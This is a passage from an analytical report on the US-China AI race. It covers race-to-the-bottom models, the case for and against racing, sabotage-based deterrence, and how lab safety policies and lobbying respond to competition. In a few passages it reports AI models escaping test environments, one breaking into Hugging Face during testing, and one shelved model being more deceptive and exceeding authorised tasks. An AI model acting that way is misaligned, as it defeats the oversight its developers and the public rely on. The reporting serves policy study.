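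Khanna also asked why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to evaluate models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points" and publish the results where appropriate. He cited reports that officials had blocked some of CAISI's assessments altogether, and asked for an explanation by 1 September. The concern is serious, even though Khanna is a political opponent of the administration. If officials can hold back results they dislike, the results they publish are much less useful for calming a panic or justifying alarm.

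The letter adds a finding that the July test did not cover. K3 reportedly escaped its test environment and reached the open internet during an outside evaluation in August. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an evaluation a month earlier, although Khanna treats the problem as a danger of Chinese models in particular. Testers need secure environments for models from any country.

Fist's other proposal, "pre-deployment hardening", depends less on good forecasts. When an American lab finds that a new model can break into software, it would warn the government and the companies that run essential services, then use the model to find and fix weak points before others have anything similar. The capability gap determines how much time there is for these repairs. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser attacks, came about four months after it, so software companies had about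 that long to fix what a model of that strength could find.

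## Why might a race make AI developers less careful?

Safety work takes time, because a company has to test a new AI system for dangerous behaviour, fix what the tests find and sometimes hold back the release. If it believes a rival is close behind, it may do less of all this. Researchers have built mathematical models of that choice since 2013. The models also help in judging the main argument for racing, that the United States must build the most powerful AI before China does.

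### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

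A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it:

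1. If the follower lets the leader win at safety level s, the follower can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s.
2. To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d.
3. Overtaking pays only if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader therefore chooses a level of care equal to the smaller of 1 and d/e, which is also the paper's result. More care than this would lose the race, while less would add risk without any benefit.

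With a lead of d = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is only 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it lets the leader win (0.6 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2), so it gains nothing by overtaking. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure a real lead or real enmity on this scale.

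The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the e in step 3 is the follower's. American labs could therefore be more cautious if Beijing minded an American victory less. Chip controls could push safety up or down. If they widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, with e at 0.4, safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If they also made China more hostile and raised e to 0.6, safety would fall back to 0.5.

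### When the leader misjudges its lead

A leader bases its safety level on the lead it thinks it has. If the true lead is 0.2 and e is 0.4, but the leader believes it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. This raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%, even though the leader would have won anyway.

Overestimating the lead is dangerous too. A leader that believes it is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.75. A follower that knows the true gap, and assumes the leader does too, chooses 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.18 when it overestimates its lead and 0.25 when it underestimates it, so a leader that is unsure has some reason to assume its lead is small.

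Estimates of the American lead in 2026 differed by months, so an American lab could find support for believing the lead was anywhere within that range. A surprise Chinese release would push the lab towards the lower estimates.

### Can knowing more about a rival raise the risk?

Accurate public figures ought to prevent such mistakes. But Armstrong and colleagues found that information can also make a race more dangerous, even when it is correct. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

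| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak. With two teams, a weak one can win only if the other is also weak, which doesn't happen often. When the teams know each other's capability, the danger comes from a close race. Two strong teams can be close, even though each would have been careful if it had not known the other's capability.

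The paper's abstract overstates this as a rule that more knowledge means more danger. With µ and e both at 0.5, two teams that know everything have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% for teams that know only their own capability. Complete ignorance is never worse than either in the model, but no government can make its labs unaware of their own capability.

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

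chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(A's score − B's score)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's *decisiveness*. If A's score is 0.2 higher, A wins 88% of the time when m is 10 but only 55% of the time when m is 1. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level again becomes the smaller of 1 and the lead divided by enmity.

In the main example, full information is riskier than private information only when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, exceeds about 6. In less decisive races, full information is safer because followers who learn they are far behind stop taking risks to catch up. The warning about information therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead nearly settles.

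*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason to favour openness. It models two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, both will find it harder to keep to a safe pace. Together, the later models make a better case for public testing of AI than the 2013 paper does.

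Some of the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their results fit badly. They use the missile gap to show how a country that wrongly thinks it is behind takes risks, but that was a contest over the number of missiles, while their model is about skimping on safety when building a new technology. The atomic bomb is a better example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the US government kept the work secret and spent heavily to finish it quickly.

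### What a follower does

In the 2013 model a tie is the most dangerous position, because a gap of zero (d = 0) gives a safety level of 0. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a different result by letting each state wait until it understands the technology better. A weak or only moderately hostile follower waits, but a very hostile one that is close enough to have a chance will gamble, so the shared risk can fall if it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may then deploy a powerful version that they would otherwise have left alone.

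A losing team can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system before the winner finishes. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include this possibility in their model, each side spends less on safety, because its own precautions only partly protect it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem for three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company wants the prize for finishing first and counts only its own share of the danger. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the incentive to finish first so that the companies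 would choose to race. The calculation therefore can't show that real companies behave this way, but it can estimate how much a common limit would help if they did.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave. In it, 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half steps, but unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

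The researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

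### The argument for racing

The models show why racing is dangerous. People who favour it often accept the danger but think losing would be worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, whatever the United States does.
2. It would be much worse if China built it first.
3. A lead of a few months would be decisive.
4. Moving faster secures that lead.

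Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the case in 2024. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but shows how a rational government could still choose it. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build, because building carries the lower risk.

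That decision is easily reversed by changing the assumptions. Washington should hold back if an agreement could cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. It should also hold back if it judged a controlled Chinese superintelligence to be 40% as bad as a catastrophe and thought China was as good as the US at keeping control. The expected loss from holding back would then be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 9.2%.

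So the second premise has to be that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe for everyone, not just worse than an American victory. The Communist Party's record of censorship and repression is a serious reason to fear its having such power, but it doesn't settle whether that would be nearly as bad as human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice when colleagues feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

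Katzke and Futerman add that an American superintelligence could destroy American democracy. The few people who controlled it, in a company or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that their country had over China. This is a good reason to worry about an American victory, though it doesn't make a Chinese one any better. American courts, voters and rival companies might limit the group's power, at least if they learned of the project in time.

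### Would a lead of months be decisive?

The case for the third premise depends on recursive self-improvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's claim that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

If AI made research ten times faster, a lab with a five-month head start on its rival would use those months to do research that would previously have taken 50. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI takes about 15 months to climb the first half of the capability scale and only three to climb the second, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top.

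AI research is already partly automated, since AI writes much of the code at leading labs. But Hendrycks and Khoja are writing about fully autonomous research. Experiments also need chips, and faster thinking wouldn't make chips ten times more plentiful.

A country with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into military power. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and also defeated nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might defeat nuclear deterrence by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defence that nothing gets through.

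*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes doubts about the advantage superintelligence would bring. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly, and sceptics point out that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production.

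The military step seems the weakest part of the argument. A missile shield has to be built at scale and work the first time, and a few months is very little time to build and test one. A lead of months could still matter a great deal in hacking, even if it didn't let the leading country disarm a nuclear power. This judgement is less certain if superintelligence can do things nobody has thought of, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

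The third premise gives developers a reason to race, but it also makes cutting corners more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that a leap sudden enough to make a short lead decisive would also leave researchers very little time to learn how to control the system.

### Does racing secure the lead?

Speed helps a leader only if its rival can't steal the results. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. A superintelligence project would be at least as tempting a target, and a stolen copy of the model's weights could erase the whole lead at once. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals will keep up if the project is easy to spy on, but may attack it before it is finished if it is well protected.

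Racing may also make the rival try harder. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric can itself do harm, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite them for the concern that it may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. The two-team model suggests how this could happen. The leader becomes less careful when talk of total victory raises the follower's enmity, or when talk of a rival catching up makes the leader think its lead is smaller.

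The usual reply is that the competition is real whatever people call it. Hendrycks and colleagues say voluntary pauses by industry cannot change governments' interest in military dominance. Politer language would not remove that interest either. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help persuade it to start.

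Katzke and Futerman's main objection is that racing is the wrong choice for any country that can trust its rival to hold back. They call the situation a *trust dilemma* and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Each country does best by making the same choice as the other. If p is the chance that China holds back, the US has an expected payoff of 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

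This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it that low because they expect even a lone racer to risk war, loss of control or tyranny. Someone who thought superintelligence was easy to control might set it at 9, and then the US would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back before doing the same. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument should therefore persuade people who already think superintelligence is very dangerous, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

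They also criticise only a race to superintelligence. A government could reject all four premises and still want its economy and army to have better AI than China's.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs or hacking data centres and, in the extreme case, by bombing them. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on which actions would bring which response, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside the centres.

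They also claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between AI powers. This goes too far, because a threat deters only if the other side expects it, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede in their later defence of the idea that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI development has none as obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line and add that deterrence can work with vague lines. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a lab can hand its research over to AI gradually, and it is hard to see at what point a rival would start bombing.

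Timing is an even bigger problem. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that self-improvement could take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. A slower pace helps their case for sabotage, but it also gives rivals time to catch up or steal the model, which weakens their claim that a short lead could be decisive. Their argument works best if self-improvement is too fast for rivals to match but slow enough for them to notice and stop it.

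Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, question whether threatening to destroy a country's AI project would deter it. They argue that the country would also lose the project by giving it up, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a country towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection, though this is a more modest benefit than preventing a bid for dominance.

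Sabotage also requires an odd level of security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a project would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its AI but open enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States reduce the fear that leads to sabotage by showing it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. In the two-team model, this would lower the follower's enmity. Such a promise is hard to make believable, since a country with overwhelming power could break it.

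### What the models leave out

In the race models, safety work only hurts a developer's chances of winning. In practice, some safety work improves the product, since customers don't want an AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files. A company may also lose sales or face lawsuits after even a small accident. So a company in a close race still has some reason to be careful.

A country can also have several competing teams. American companies race one another, and they might cut corners even if China had no AI industry. In the 2013 model, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row of the table above, so a policy aimed only at China would leave much of the problem in place.

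The teams in the 2013 model cannot agree to wait, and neither that model nor the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues allows for theft or war. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees to stay out of the dangerous part of the race.

The models also assume that everyone knows how much safety a precaution adds. Real developers don't know this, and optimistic ones may take more risk than they intend.

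Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their model. They assume that both states know how decisive the race is. A state that thought a small lead would settle very little might still cut corners to keep up if it wrongly believed that the other state expected a small lead to settle everything.

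## Has the race argument changed decisions about safety?

A company that skips a test because a rival is close will seldom admit it. But some AI companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies, and politicians have openly cited China when opposing rules. In other cases, competition is only the probable reason for a decision, or critics allege that it was the reason when another explanation fits equally well.

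### Clauses for a careless rival

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. A "Critical" model needs them during development as well. But OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

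- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

This reasoning works best for misuse. If anyone can download a model that helps build a weapon, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects fewer people. It works badly for loss of control, because an AI that deceives its operators is a new danger however many others already exist. The third condition is also weaker than it looks, because if every company only has to be a little more careful than the most reckless one, they can all end up almost as reckless.

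Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The criticised sentence, "we may adjust our requirements", comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lists the conditions immediately afterwards. A less conspicuous passage may have deserved more scrutiny. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether any model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that step, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary approval without any public notice.

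OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) lists stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards among the changes that go with it. OpenAI was tightening its rules just after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had given it a possible reason to loosen them by carrying out simulated cyberattacks when asked. However, K3 may not have reached OpenAI's High level.

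Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. It has already changed its policy and cited competition as the reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if necessary. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February and dropped the pause commitment.

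The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, one that no company can solve alone. If one developer stopped to add safeguards and others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the commitment in anticipation of a problem.

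Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes another reason for the change besides competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards, or even stop work, once it declared that a model had reached a dangerous level, so it had an incentive not to make that declaration. The analysis also points out that the commitment had always had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The next version allowed this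 whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The practical change is in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to raise them in certain circumstances. For a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, the policy covers two cases:

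| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

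The race models predict that a leader will be careful when its lead is large and less careful when the gap closes. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its own estimate of its lead, so a surprise release from any company could end the obligation. Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in cases the table does not cover, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

One of the weakened commitments would have helped the United States against China, so a government that wanted to win a race would want it kept. Anthropic used to plan for security strong enough to protect a model's weights from theft by a foreign state. It now lists this as a recommendation to the industry and promises ambitious security research instead.

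Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to think better of it, partly because Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* focuses on whether Anthropic broke its promises and can still be trusted. This objection is more serious, because a company that drops a commitment before the feared situation arrives gives its competitors less reason to rely on its next one, and the new policy only works if companies believe each other.

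Google DeepMind had already adopted similar language in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did.

### Is the rival Chinese or American?

Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's names a country, and for most of 2026 the closest competitors of each were American. To show that nobody would soon match its best model, Anthropic would first have to rule out OpenAI and Google, which were much closer to doing so than Moonshot. The competitors Kaplan described as "blazing ahead" in February were probably American too, since K3 was still five months away.

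A law could address competition between American AI companies by holding them all to the same standard, and Anthropic has asked for one. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft. He wants independent testers to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed.

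In the same essay, Amodei calls for tighter chip controls and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. So someone can take the contest with China very seriously and still want binding rules at home. His position does suit his company, because Anthropic already does much of the testing he wants to require, and chip controls hold back competitors that American law can't regulate.

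China matters more to Anthropic's second promise. If a Chinese lab were about to build an equally powerful model with poor safeguards, Anthropic could not say that all its competitors were being careful, so the promise would not require it to delay. American rules alone would not restore that requirement. OpenAI also treats commercial and national rivalry separately. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman look at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. They credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and write that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems.

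The race between companies has changed written safety policies, as Anthropic has said. The claim that fear of China did the same is only an inference.

### China in the fight over state laws

Politicians and lobbyists cite China much more freely. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most powerful models before release. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. His veto message does not show that the China argument influenced him, though critics can allege that it did.

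The dispute then moved to Washington, where companies wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, either by overriding them with a federal rule or by forbidding them. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's competitive edge. Its chief executive argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies and give China a chance to pull ahead.

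In May 2025, the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1, so the race argument failed its first big test. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified the order partly by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. This is about as clear as evidence of the race argument's influence gets, though he also cited the complaint that companies struggle to comply with fifty sets of rules.

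States have continued to legislate, and Amodei lists three laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. All three mainly require companies to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, which is much less than SB 1047 would have required. Amodei, who had mixed feelings about SB 1047, says he preferred a lighter approach because nobody knew in 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have required a lot of useless work and missed the real dangers. Opponents of regulation could also claim some credit for the lighter approach.

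### The White House on guardrails

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, later used R1 to defend the decision. He argued that the model showed Trump was right, because Biden's order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. R1 cannot have caused the decision, since Republicans had promised it in their platform the summer before.

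The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by presenting AI as a race that the United States must win for "global dominance". It recommends removing regulatory barriers and discourages state regulation, so the race is a stated reason for having fewer rules. But the plan also calls for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for government testing of dangerous capabilities, so speed was not the administration's only concern.

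Transformer reports an effect of the plan in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan was published. A Chinese participant told the group that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is only one remark, but it fits the concern that race talk in one country weakens the people urging caution in the other.

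By November 2026 Trump had softened a little. Early that month Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He treats the lead over China as a limit on how much safety the country can pursue. How much it can pursue within that limit depends on how far safety measures would slow the United States, which he did not estimate.

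### Who promoted the race story?

AI companies have been warning Washington about China since 2017, according to Transformer, whose account draws on a research paper that its writer co-authored. *The New Yorker* later reported that Altman warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official eventually concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

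The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that America "must win the AI war". OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan that spring mentioned China more than 30 times. The company used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back pro-AI candidates and oppose policies that it believes would help China.

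Companies' promotion of the story is therefore well documented, but its effect is harder to establish because the administration's most influential advisers already agreed with them. Several of these advisers came from the same firms. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

People who want more safety have also used the race argument, as Transformer acknowledges. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks helped to design the Biden administration's chip controls. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded some of their organisations and is also Transformer's main funder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

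The companies' best defence is that the competition is real. Chinese labs were only three to six months behind in the second half of 2026, and a lobbyist's argument can be correct even when it is self-serving. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. It mainly objects to the claim that Beijing is racing for superintelligence, and the evidence for that claim is thin.

OpenAI has since used American leadership as an argument for rules. Its policy post calling for a federal framework objects that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing serious risks, and describes public standards and independent checks as essential to American leadership. OpenAI still wants the framework to avoid driving innovation overseas. Because the leadership argument can support both deregulation and regulation, it probably explains little about why a government chose either, though it may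 explain more about the words lobbyists used.

### Does race talk change people's minds?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this on 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read a short news article, chosen at random from three:

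- a security official arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking making a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity

All the participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

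On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement about investing and the one about cooperating, and the articles did little to change their views. But those who had read Musk's warning agreed more with cooperating than with investing.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of race framing, because even the people who saw no article had just read that a race was under way. Its questions were also about military spending rather than safety rules, and it took place four years before ChatGPT. Researchers could better test the present dispute by describing the same safety law to everyone, mentioning China to a random half, and comparing support. That would still measure public opinion, whereas the companies aim their advertisements and testimony mostly at a few hundred officials and legislators.

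### Decisions that went the other way

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily slowed down while its competitors kept going. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It had concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had underestimated that model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it.

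This restraint followed an accident, and a company with a damaged reputation had commercial reasons for it. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary from the site ai-today.org, OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage and warned that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, because people needed to be confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026, a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle). Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes.

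Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

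This is the best counterexample to the idea that competition always overrides safety, because OpenAI held back a nearly finished product despite having strong rivals. But the delay was about a month, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and that worried only the safety team. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

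Moonshot's case is more surprising, since in race models, the company that is behind takes more risks. K3 had helped with attacks "without pushback" in the British and American tests, according to The Decoder. Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

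Removing the material during training makes sense for an open-weight model, because users can switch off a filter that sits outside it. But the effect was modest. K3 had scored 33% on the same test, so its successor was still far better at hacking even with the material removed, and a determined user could train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. It may also have wanted to calm US officials, who had been threatening it with sanctions since July. The lost hacking skill would have mattered to few of its paying customers.

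American safeguards may have slowed Moonshot down too. The White House alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Claude. The Decoder suggests that this left K3 weak at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks and the copied answers would have contained little on the subject. If so, a safety measure helped to preserve the American lead. The explanation is speculative, and K3.1 Pro scored much higher three months later, so any such obstacle did not last.

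Since August 2023, the Chinese government has also required companies to register most public chatbots and complete a security assessment. Officials are concerned mainly with political and other forbidden content rather than weapons or loss of control, although a non-binding national framework from September 2025 covers those dangers as well. Beijing has thus made its own companies spend time and money on compliance during the supposed race, mostly to protect its control over information.

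### What do safety rules cost?

The claim that safety rules would hand the lead to China is partly a claim about numbers, and the blogger Scott Alexander has tried to work them out. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025, deals with laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. His estimate runs as follows:

1. Two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so its own testing might cost $25 million.
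2. Training a model of the next generation might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would add at most a thousandth.
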